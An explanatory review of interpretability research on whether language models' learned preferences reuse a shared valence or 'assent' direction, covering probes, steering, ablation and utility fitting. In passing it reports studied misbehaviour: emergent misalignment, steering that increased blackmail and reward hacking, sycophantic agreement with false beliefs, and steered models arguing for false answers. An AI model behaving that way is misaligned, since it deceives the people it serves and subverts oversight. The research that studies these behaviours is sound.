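# Do learned preferences in language models reuse a general good-versus-bad direction?

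## What the question means and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and further training gives it preferences. "Preference" here means only that the model reliably picks some options over others, such as certain tasks, certain answers, or refusing certain requests. For example, a model could learn in training to pick the word "grapefruit" from any list that contains it. The model could store a new fact about that one word, with no bearing on anything else. Or it could mark the word as good, on a scale of good and bad that it already applies to kind acts and correct sums. Both versions would pick "grapefruit" every time, so researchers cannot distinguish them by their behaviour on the training task.

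In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) ran an experiment close to this one. They first found a scale in the internal numbers of the open model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current attempt is likely to succeed. They call it the value axis. Then they trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one preferred word over three or four others, using a training objective that did not refer to the axis. They checked which word in a list scored highest on the axis. The preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

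That is suggestive, but another word still ranked first in nearly two thirds of trials, and the axis may not measure liking. The word's score rose only when it appeared in the model's own reply, not in the user's list, and artificially raising an option's score in the list did not make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues think the axis reflects the model's confidence in its current reply. If so, when a model that has learned to say "grapefruit" says it, the higher score reflects confidence that the reply is going well, regardless of where the model stores the preference itself.

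Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated settings. The wider question became prominent with this finding, called emergent misalignment, and with the phrase "central preference vector", which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used in response.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Soligo (2025) studied, that list has 5,120 numbers. The residual stream is the activation that each layer reads from and adds to, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

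An activation with 5,120 entries is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v of length 1 is the dot product h · v, which measures how far h extends along v. The hypothesis is that one direction separates what the model treats as good from what it treats as bad, across many subjects. "Valence" is the usual word for the goodness or badness attached to a thing, and using it does not imply that the model feels anything.

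The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation over one set of examples minus the average over a contrasting set. Jiang and colleagues built the value axis this way from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". In a paragraph written just after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the mean activation before the dash from the mean activation after it.

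A linear probe is a small model that learns to predict a quantity from a language model's activations, h. It computes w · h + b, where training sets the vector w and the constant b, and w serves as the direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict how strongly a model favours each of several thousand tasks, and they call its w the preference vector. They distinguish evaluative representations, which encode how favourable a thing is to the model in its present context, from descriptive ones, which encode some other property. For an ice cream, being good is evaluative and being cold is descriptive. If a model happens to like mathematics, a direction that encodes whether a task is mathematical will predict many of its choices without encoding liking.

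Two interventions test whether a direction v affects the model's behaviour. Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation replaces h with h − (h · v)v, which sets the projection onto v to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and the result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Jiang and colleagues used on their words, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely, without a separate model to score them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, receives a reward for each, and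 becomes more likely to produce the kinds that received higher rewards. Developers combine these stages in different orders. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at any point during training.

Pretraining text is full of praise, blame, reviews and corrections, so a base model probably learns to represent good and bad before any preference training. Later training may or may not use that representation.

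### Three claims

The idea that learned preferences reuse a general direction contains three claims:

- **Existence.** A general good-versus-bad direction is present before preference training begins.
- **Attachment.** Preference training changes where things fall along that direction, and the model's choices depend on the change.
- **Sharing.** Preferences with different content, say for a word, for a kind of task and for refusing harmful requests, attach to the same direction.

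A base model could have a usable direction for valence that post-training doesn't use. Or one preference could use that direction while refusal depends on a separate mechanism. Two preferences could even share a direction that post-training created, rather than one already in the base model.

Evidence that the direction already existed has to come from an earlier checkpoint, and several of the best-known results do not provide it. Jiang and colleagues did not examine whether the value axis comes from pretraining. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found that judgments of what is good and judgments of what is true share one direction, the Valence-Assent Axis. They think it probably emerges in pretraining, but all eight models they tested had already been instruction-tuned. The abstract of *Reinforcement Learning in Language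 Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* does report a test on earlier checkpoints. Directions extracted from models trained on a maze had much the same effects in those models before maze training.

A direction can be present in the base model without affecting what that model does. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model breaks off a line of reasoning and tries another. They ran reasoning transcripts through a base Llama model and computed a direction from its activations shortly before each backtrack. Steering with that direction made the reasoning-trained version of the model backtrack. It never made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried, and neither did a direction taken from the reasoning model. So a direction can "exist before training" in a weak sense, where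 base-model activations already vary along it in a meaningful way, or in a strong sense, where it already shapes what the base model does. The reuse Ward and colleagues describe requires only the weak sense.

Attachment can be tested by comparing the model before and after training. The preferred thing should move along a direction fixed in advance, while comparable things that the training did not favour should stay put. The word experiment's strongest evidence comes from this comparison. In ordinary sentences, preferred words rose about 25 times as much along the direction as the 49 control words. But the rise could be a consequence of the preference rather than how the model stores it. A firmer test would ablate the old direction in the trained model and check whether the preference for "grapefruit" disappears.

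Testing whether preferences share a direction requires at least two preferences that were learned separately. It also requires a way to decide whether two directions are the same, which is harder than it sounds.

### When two directions count as the same

The usual measure of geometric similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Another common method is to project a set of activations onto both directions and correlate the two lists of projections, which can give a very different result from the cosine.

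Suppose activations had only two entries, x and y, and take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. Let x and y vary independently, x with a standard deviation of 10 and y with a standard deviation of 1. The projection onto the first direction is x, and the projection onto the second is 0.6x + 0.8y. Then:

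- the covariance of the projections is 0.6 × 10² = 60;
- their standard deviations are 10 and √(0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 1) ≈ 6.05;
- their correlation is 60 / (10 × 6.05) ≈ 0.99.

The projections would fall almost on a straight line if plotted against each other, because x varies so much that it outweighs y in both. If x and y had equal spreads, the correlation would drop to 0.6. If their original spreads were swapped, it would drop to about 0.07, with the directions unchanged.

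The difference matters when someone steers the model. Adding 10 units along (1, 0) moves x by one standard deviation and doesn't change y, while adding 10 units along (0.6, 0.8) moves x by 0.6 standard deviations and y by eight standard deviations. If a later layer acts on y, the two interventions will have quite different results.

Real models show the same gap. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Lu and colleagues compared their axis with one derived from judgments of whether single words are positive or negative. Projections onto the two axes correlate at 0.964, but the similarity between the axes is only 0.556. For an axis derived from true and false claims about alphabetical order, the figures are 0.995 and 0.640. The main text calls this near-perfect alignment, which is a fair description of the projections.

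The cosine of 0.556 should be compared with cosines between directions built by the same method from unrelated material. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but that baseline may be too low because activations are far from random. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that random pairs of activations had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers it examined, because they all share a large common component. Subtracting one mean from another removes much of that component, though a few high-variance dimensions can still make unrelated directions similar.

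Even two estimates of the same direction rarely agree perfectly, which limits how high a cosine we can expect between two different preferences. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extracted directions for compassion and honesty by two methods. The cosines between the two methods' directions were mostly 0.94 to 0.99, but only 0.80 for honesty in one model. When Gilg and colleagues refitted their preference vector with one of its five task sources left out, its cosine with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. A cosine of 0.6 between two different preferences is lower than any of these, but not low enough to rule out a large shared part.

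### Transfer

A probe that has learned something general should work on topics left out of its training. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on all but one topic and tested it on the remaining one. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's measured preferences at about 0.83, compared with 0.87 on topics included in training. To check whether the probe was relying only on each task's content, they trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents that content but not Gemma's attitude to it. The second probe predicted Gemma's preferences less well.

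Transfer between probes depends on how correlated their projections are, so it has the same problem as the worked example. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for several kinds of truth and tested each probe on the other kinds. A cosine reweighted by the covariance of the test data, which amounts to the correlation of the projections, explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Good transfer is therefore stronger evidence that two directions give similar readings on the data tested than that they are the same direction.

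Failed transfer is also ambiguous. Probes for ordinary truth were nearly useless on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to suit the user, yet a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific directions coexist, and that probes trained on narrow data miss the general ones. Alternatively, the joint probe may have combined separate directions into one that the model doesn't use. If one preference separates good from bad along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), a probe trained on either fails on the other, but the direction (1, 1) separates both, even though the two share nothing in the model. Ying and colleagues allow for something like this, because steering along their general direction made a model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while steering along most of the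 specific directions made it better.

### Causal tests and controls

Steering tests whether adding a direction brings on a behaviour, and ablation tests whether removing it suppresses the behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard expectation that both will happen, but a direction can pass one test and fail the other. Gilg and colleagues moved the rate at which Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99% by adding the preference vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. When they ablated the same direction, the model still made its usual choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. The direction can therefore change the model's choices, but the model does not need it to choose. Gilg and colleagues claim that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one.

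A probe that predicts preferences accurately also may not give control over them. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences slightly better than in Gemma, but steering barely changed the model's choices. This was a pilot on ten pairs of tasks, and the model's different architecture may explain the weak effect, but the result is enough to show that a probe's accuracy cannot replace a causal test.

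Any such test also needs a comparison with other disturbances of the same size. Ward and colleagues found that random noise made their reasoning model write "Wait" more often, so they had to show that the backtracking direction did considerably more than noise, and more than directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step. In Gemma, steering along a random direction had no effect on choices, but ablating one disturbed them more than ablating the preference vector did. Random directions are too easy a comparison for the claim that learned preferences share a good-versus-bad direction. A better comparison is a direction for a strong contrast unrelated to good and bad, such as formal versus casual writing, built at the same layer by the same method. If new preferences line up with that direction just as well, the overlap reflects how training moves activations in general and has no special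 connection to value.

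## Is there one direction for good, bad, true and false?

Researchers first looked for sentiment and truth separately, and found a direction for each. Tigges and colleagues found a direction that separates positive from negative text and affects a model's predictions, as Khan, Ather and colleagues note in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026). Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a direction separates true from false statements, and that a probe trained on one subject can work on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a baseline that uses only a statement's wording. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on claims about Spanish translations, where the wording baseline was close to chance.

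But a probe can separate true statements from false ones without having learned to detect truth. In the model Llama-2-13B, a probe trained on claims like "60 is larger than 50" was only 7% accurate on claims like "60 is smaller than 50", as would be expected if it had learned whether the first number is bigger. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler similarly found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. In their account, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises, truth needs two dimensions, with a separate direction for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

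The Valence-Assent Axis is a bolder proposal, because it puts "good" and "true" on one direction.

### Finding the axis

Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version of the task, the model answered A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it rated the statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

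They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The method uses no labels, so the first component need not be related to the model's opinion.

At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance in the activations, and projections onto it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's verdict. No other component had a correlation above 0.3, though the second seemed to reflect how strong the judgment was. Lu and colleagues chose layer 28 because the components from the two versions of the task were most similar there (0.761). The letter A and the digit 9 have little in common except that both express support, so the axis can't simply be a preference for one letter.

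The size of the first component depends partly on the experiment's design. Every prompt used the same template, so the prompts differed mainly in their topic and in the answer the model was about to give. Lu and colleagues also built the axis from 134 statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. If it had supported nearly all of them, the verdict would have varied little, and the first component might have captured some other property. The 26.3% therefore applies to this task and doesn't measure how much of the model's activity concerns value in general.

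### What steering does

The next experiment steered the model along the axis in tasks that weren't used to build it. In one format, the model labelled news headlines M for positive or N for negative. In the other, it rated them from 0 to 9. Steering towards "support" made it judge the headlines as more positive in both formats.

In another test, the model saw a meaningless string of Xs followed by two words and had to pick one of the words. In 80 pairs, such as "gain" and "loss" or "kind" and "cruel", one word was better than the other. The other 20 pairs, such as "banana" and "apple", were neutral. Steering moved the choice towards the better word, with a regression slope of 0.795. For neutral pairs the slope was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

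In the same model, projections onto the assent axis correlate with projections onto the separate valence and truth axes (0.964 and 0.995) and onto an axis built from 1,000 sums, half of them incorrect (0.988). These correlations are the evidence for the name "assent", which here means the model's endorsement of a claim.

The main results held in all eight models tested, which were five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one model each from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In every model, steering changed both value judgments and the sentiment of headlines. The similarity between the original axis and the valence axis varied much more, from 0.327 in Mistral to 0.684 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, although the projections correlated at 0.861 or higher in every model.

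### Arguing for false answers

Steering also changed the models' reasoning. In one task, the model had to write out its reasoning and then say whether a claim such as "'ice' comes before 'house' in alphabetical order" was right or wrong. When Lu and colleagues steered towards "right", the model would often argue that "i" comes before "h" and conclude that the claim was right. They call this a coherent hallucination, because the argument supports the answer but rests on something false. Sometimes the reasoning stayed correct and the answer changed anyway. At one steering strength, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that "house" comes before "ice", then answered that the claim was right.

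The same thing happened with 30 factual questions. When asked whether toads are frogs, the model listed differences between the two if steered towards "no", and described their place in biological classification if steered towards "yes". The strongest steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 on the alphabet task and about 19 on the factual questions. The effect on factual questions appeared in all eight models and did not shrink with model size.

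On contested topics, where neither side is simply false, the model could argue for either side, often soundly. Another language model graded 66.7% of the arguments as sound under the strongest push towards opposition, and 36.7% under the strongest push towards support. The grader's scores for factual correctness agreed closely with those of two human experts.

So the axis influences more than the final word of an answer. A learned preference attached to such an axis could affect which facts a model brings up as well as which option it picks, depending on what the axis represents.

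### Goodness or "yes"?

Nearly every task in the study asks for one of two verdicts, and the favourable verdict is always the affirmative one (support, positive, right, yes). An axis for goodness would therefore give the same results on these tasks as an axis for agreement.

The high correlations do little to settle this. When a task has two possible answers, the activations just before the answer may fall into two groups. Suppose that two directions both separate the groups, with averages 6 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Suppose also that the variation within the groups is completely unrelated between the two directions. Then:

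- the covariance of the projections is 3 × 3 = 9, because each group's average lies 3 units from the overall average;
- the variance along each direction is 3² + 1² = 10;
- the correlation is 9/10 = 0.9.

If the averages were 10 units apart, the correlation would be about 0.96. A correlation like 0.995 therefore shows that the original axis separates "right" from "wrong" answers very cleanly. This matters because the axis came from opinions and might not have separated them at all. But it doesn't show that the model places good things and true things on the same fine-grained scale. Correlations within the "right" answers alone, and within the "wrong" answers alone, would test that better.

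The study used different answers for different tasks (A and B, M and N, "right" and "wrong", digits), which rules out a bias towards one particular token. The supplement tests whether the axis follows the truth or the model's answer on the alphabet task. Gemma-2-9B was right on only 51% of these questions, which is about chance. Its position on the axis predicted its own answers perfectly, but the truth only moderately well. In seven of the eight models, all except the largest Qwen, the axis predicted the model's answer better than it predicted the truth. So the "true" end of the axis represents what the model is about to call true, which fits the word "assent" in the axis's name.

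The word-pair test is the best evidence for valence. A tendency to say yes can't explain the result, because the model has no claim to agree with when it chooses between "gain" and "loss". However, the published slope pools all 80 pairs, which included "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose". A third possibility is that the axis makes favourable words such as "right", "positive", "support" and "kind" more likely as outputs, without representing whether the thing being judged is good.

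None of the prompts that Lu and colleagues list reverses the question by asking, for example, whether a headline is negative, with yes or no as the answer. This control would help distinguish between two interpretations of the axis. Steering towards the "good" end should make the model more likely to answer "no" if the axis represents how good the news seems, but more likely to answer "yes" if it represents assent.

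*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses this kind of reversal to study behaviour. Models judge the same action under two questions, "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model says yes to exactly one. The bias towards yes is the probability of yes to the first question plus the probability of yes to the second, minus 1. A model that says yes 70% of the time to one and 50% to the other has a bias of 0.2, regardless of how it judges the action. User pressure shifted this bias towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and type of pressure, and towards "yes" in nine. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. A model's bias towards "yes" or "no" can therefore differ from its verdict, and a single axis could be tracking either.

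The results on reasoning have the same weakness. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a push along a supposed truth direction may simply bias the model towards one answer on every trial. Accuracy would then rise where that answer is correct and fall where it is wrong, which is the pattern Lu and colleagues saw. Their experiments are good evidence that a push towards an answer changes the model's argument for it, but they don't establish that the push acts on a representation of goodness or truth.

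### Separating truth from agreement

Some evidence for a link between good and true comes from tests in which the model isn't asked for a verdict. Ying and colleagues recorded activations while the model's turn contained a statement. Probes trained on factual, logical or fictional truth also separated statements describing ethical conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information," from those describing unethical conduct. Gilg and colleagues trained a preference vector only on choices between tasks, and it also separates true statements from false ones.

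These probes may still be detecting something that usually accompanies truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) suggests this could be how likely the statement is as text, whether it fits the beliefs of the character the model is playing, or whether it complies with an instruction. The study builds datasets in which each of these is inversely related to truth. A similar test for ethical statements would need examples of surprising good conduct and ordinary bad conduct.

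Other studies distinguish between what a model asserts and what its truth direction represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on the right identity in 98.4% of answers. They measured how true the model represented false claims that the person would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Training moved these claims only 0.05 towards true.

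Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the claim, in the user's turn, while Lu and colleagues read it just before the model gives its verdict. The two results are compatible, because the activations could encode that a claim is false at the first position and that the model will endorse it at the second. Together, they suggest that the Valence-Assent Axis is more closely related to the coming answer than to a stored belief about the claim.

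Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. In models that showed it, falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators moved by 0.28 on the same scale. Harmful training can therefore change what registers as true in a model as well as how it behaves, though the cause could be a change in the model's character rather than a shared axis.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports the sharpest separation between facts and opinions. The study compares attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, across twelve open models. Many of the same heads respond to a false claim whether the model is judging it in isolation or under pressure to agree with a user. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69%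 to 70%).

Agreement with opinions also used many of these heads, but the heads wrote in a different direction. The cosine between the opinion direction and the direction for factual correctness was below 0.14 in absolute value on all five models tested, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between the directions for sycophancy and factual falsehood. If one axis carried every kind of agreement, the opinion and fact directions should have been more similar. Lu and colleagues found a much higher similarity, 0.640, between their opinion and truth axes, but they took the largest component of variation, while Pandey subtracted averages over fixed categories of prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also reports that asking a model to assess correctness changes the geometry of its truth directions. For both reasons, neither the low similarity nor the high one can be generalized to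 all language models.

The answer may also depend on the layer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared honest agreement, where a model repeats a user's correct claim, with sycophancy, where it repeats a false one. The claims were about simple facts or arithmetic, and the model could give the right answer in both cases. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so the model had a general signal for agreement but did not yet separate the two. By layer 25 the cosine had dropped to about 0.07, and it rose somewhat in later layers.

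Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for praising the user had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer. Steering along any one of the three directions mostly changed only that behaviour. This is evidence against a single direction controlling everything agreeable in a model's replies. It is weaker evidence about evaluation, since a model can write "You are brilliant" as a matter of style without representing anything as good.

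### Emotion concepts

Stories about emotions avoid the yes-or-no problem, because the model reads them without giving a verdict. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used such stories to identify 171 directions for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026) reconstructed the method and applied it to two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

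A language model writes short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without naming the emotion. The researchers run the stories through the model under study and average its activations for each emotion. They then run emotionally neutral texts through the model, find the main directions along which those activations vary, and remove these directions from each average. This leaves one direction for each of the 171 emotions, and principal component analysis shows how these directions differ from one another. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to build a single valence vector.

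In Claude, the first component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, meaning how pleasant each emotion is. The second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how intense or activated the emotion is. Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations for the first component of 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, so valence is a main dimension among emotion concepts in all three models. This is partly expected from the choice of concepts, because emotions differ greatly in pleasantness. A model that represented them accurately would probably have valence as its first component even if it used that dimension for nothing else.

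The effects on behaviour are therefore more important. Van der Ben and colleagues report that steering with the emotion directions changed Claude's preferences and increased blackmail and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. So directions derived from stories about fictional characters can influence what the model itself prefers. This supports the idea that preferences draw on general emotional concepts, but it doesn't show that training stored the preferences in those concepts. Claude had also been through post-training, so the result can't show that the directions formed during pretraining.

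The replication did not include steering, and it found that the valence direction changes from layer to layer. In Apertus, using stories it had written, the absolute cosine similarity between the valence directions of any two layers was at most 0.49. In Gemma, the first component correlated most strongly with valence in the earlier layers, and with the Apertus stories this correlation had fallen to near zero by layer 18. But the overall arrangement of the emotions in Gemma changed little across layers, so information about valence probably survived in other directions. Claims about a model's valence direction therefore need to specify a layer.

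The measured similarity between emotional valence and sentiment directions depends heavily on how researchers clean them up. Khan and colleagues built a valence direction from four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, and compared it with a direction for positive and negative tweets. In the smaller model, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.076, but it rose to 0.717 after they removed a single component that accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text. Steering the smaller model with the cleaned valence direction changed its judgments of tweets almost as much as steering with the sentiment direction did (0.393 against 0.398 at the highest strength). The effect was about twice that of the most effective of 50 random directions. On film reviews, the sentiment direction was clearly more effective.

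Neither model depended entirely on these directions. When Khan and colleagues removed the whole space spanned by the eight emotion directions, the larger model's accuracy on tweets fell from 87.5% to 77.8%, still far above chance. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports an even smaller effect from removing a single valence direction in Qwen3-4B. After the removal, a retrained sentiment probe's score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models apparently hold the same information about good and bad in several places.

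Good and bad may even depend on different layers. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find where a difference arises. Across several open models, the effect of bad news was concentrated in early layers, while that of good news peaked in the middle to late layers. These results suggest that bad is not simply the reverse of good in these models, although a single line can still separate the two at a given layer.

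Moral judgment also seems to involve several directions. Some psychologists divide it into a handful of foundations, such as care and fairness. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for these foundations. They form during pretraining, and post-training then selectively rewires them. Distinct directions can share a component, so a general good-versus-bad direction could still underlie them. Reuse could also be narrower. For example, a learned aversion to cruelty could attach to an existing direction for harm without affecting how the model judges whether a sum is correct or picks a word.

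## How a model's choices between tasks are represented

Most of the evidence so far comes from judgments, such as whether a headline is good news. A choice between two tasks is closer to an ordinary preference, because the model does one task instead of the other. Gilg and colleagues derived their preference vector from such choices, using a method other researchers had developed to measure what language models value.

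### From choices to utilities

A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent favours an option. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to find the utilities implied by a language model's choices and to change undesirable ones. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

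A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a strict ranking wouldn't fit its answers. Mazeika and colleagues instead used a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. An outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is the probability that the value drawn for x is the higher of the two:

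P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose writing a story has a mean utility of 1 and filling in a form has a mean utility of 0. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model picks the story with probability Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the probability drops to Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76. A fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

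Adding 10 to every mean would leave all of these probabilities unchanged, so the utilities have no natural zero. They can show that a model prefers fiction to fraud, but not whether it treats fraud as bad or only as less good. A probe trained on utilities therefore finds a scale from worse to better, and researchers need other evidence to locate the point on it below which the model treats tasks as bad.

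The formula fits well only if the choices are fairly consistent. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would form cycles in a quarter of triples. The largest models also named their highest-utility option in answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

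But consistent answers don't show that anything inside the model works like a utility. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes between a scale that summarises an agent's choices and an internal quantity that produces them. The summary could be accurate even if the model made each choice through a different process. A consistent ranking also doesn't always carry over to other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote entries for competitions in which winning would fund some outcome. The fitted utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices between outcomes in every case, but the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour when the outcomes served as prizes.

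### Finding the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues applied the method to 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Their prompt presented two tasks and asked the model to choose one and complete it, so the model had to act on its choice as well as state it. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that Gemma-3-27B strongly favours mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests. Utilities from repeat measurements correlated with the original ones at 0.94, so the preferences are stable.

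To train the probe, Gilg and colleagues gave the model one task at a time, without asking it to choose, and recorded the activation at the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the user's message. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000, and tested it on the remaining 1,000. The probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. Probes with correlations this high still make many mistakes when predicting which of two tasks the model will choose. In the earlier report, a Gemma probe with a correlation of 0.86 predicted the choice correctly 77% of the time.

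On topics left out of training, the correlation was still 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen, which is strong evidence that the probe did more than learn a list of popular topics. Its lead over the text-encoder baseline also grew on these topics. However, that baseline isn't purely descriptive, because its probe learned from the same utilities and text encoders may themselves represent how appealing a task is.

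The earlier report also gives evidence on whether the direction existed before post-training. It trained a probe on the base version of Gemma to predict the preferences of the post-trained version. The probe reached a correlation of 0.63, although its accuracy fell more on new topics than that of the post-trained model's probe. On new topics, the post-trained model's probe reached 0.82 and a small text encoder reached 0.35. The base model therefore contains a good deal of information about what the post-trained model will prefer. The gap between the two models' probes was widest for mathematics, coding, and harmful or other safety-related requests, all of which post-training targets.

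The base-model result doesn't show that post-training reused an existing direction. A base model might represent what various kinds of people would like to do, and post-training could apply that representation to the Assistant. Or the base model might represent only facts that happen to predict the later preferences, such as how clear or harmful a request is. The earlier report considers both possibilities. Testing them would require applying the base model's direction, unchanged, to the post-trained model.

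Gilg and colleagues tested how well the preference vector separates true statements from false ones, using 500 of each about facts that both models knew. They either asked the model to say the statement or inserted it as the model's own answer. True statements scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

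This result fits the idea that "good" and "true" share a direction, but a simpler explanation could be that the vector reflects the model's attitude to making the statement. Post-training usually teaches models to be honest, so the Assistant would tend to avoid saying false things, even without a general link between truth and goodness. The text encoder also separated the statements about as well as the preference vector did, so this result is weaker evidence about Gemma's internal evaluation than the tests on held-out topics are.

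### How the vector affects a choice

A fairly small amount of steering raised the rate at which Gemma chose a task from about 1% to about 99%. Across 150 pairs of tasks, Gilg and colleagues shifted the two tasks' activations in opposite directions at layer 23, each by 6% of the typical activation length. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other benign, even though Gemma normally has a strong preference in such pairs. Gilg and colleagues chose the 6% limit after looking at these results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but that choice can't plausibly explain an effect this large.

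Steering only one task had a weaker effect. When both tasks were benign, subtracting the vector from one could stop Gemma from choosing it, but adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already assigns a high value to most ordinary tasks, which leaves little room to raise it. A single scale with an upper limit would produce this pattern.

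The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In the earlier report, steering with the direction from layer 31 moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though Gemma was undecided on the pairs tested. In the later experiments, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at layer 23. The probe generalises best at layer 32, so a preference is easiest to read at a later layer than the one where steering has the most effect.

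Another experiment suggests why. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders, then copied the activation at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other. Copying it at every layer flipped Gemma's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. When they copied it at one layer at a time, the flips came mostly between layers 25 and 34. By that stage, the end-of-turn token seems to hold a choice the model has already made, which later layers use to write the reply.

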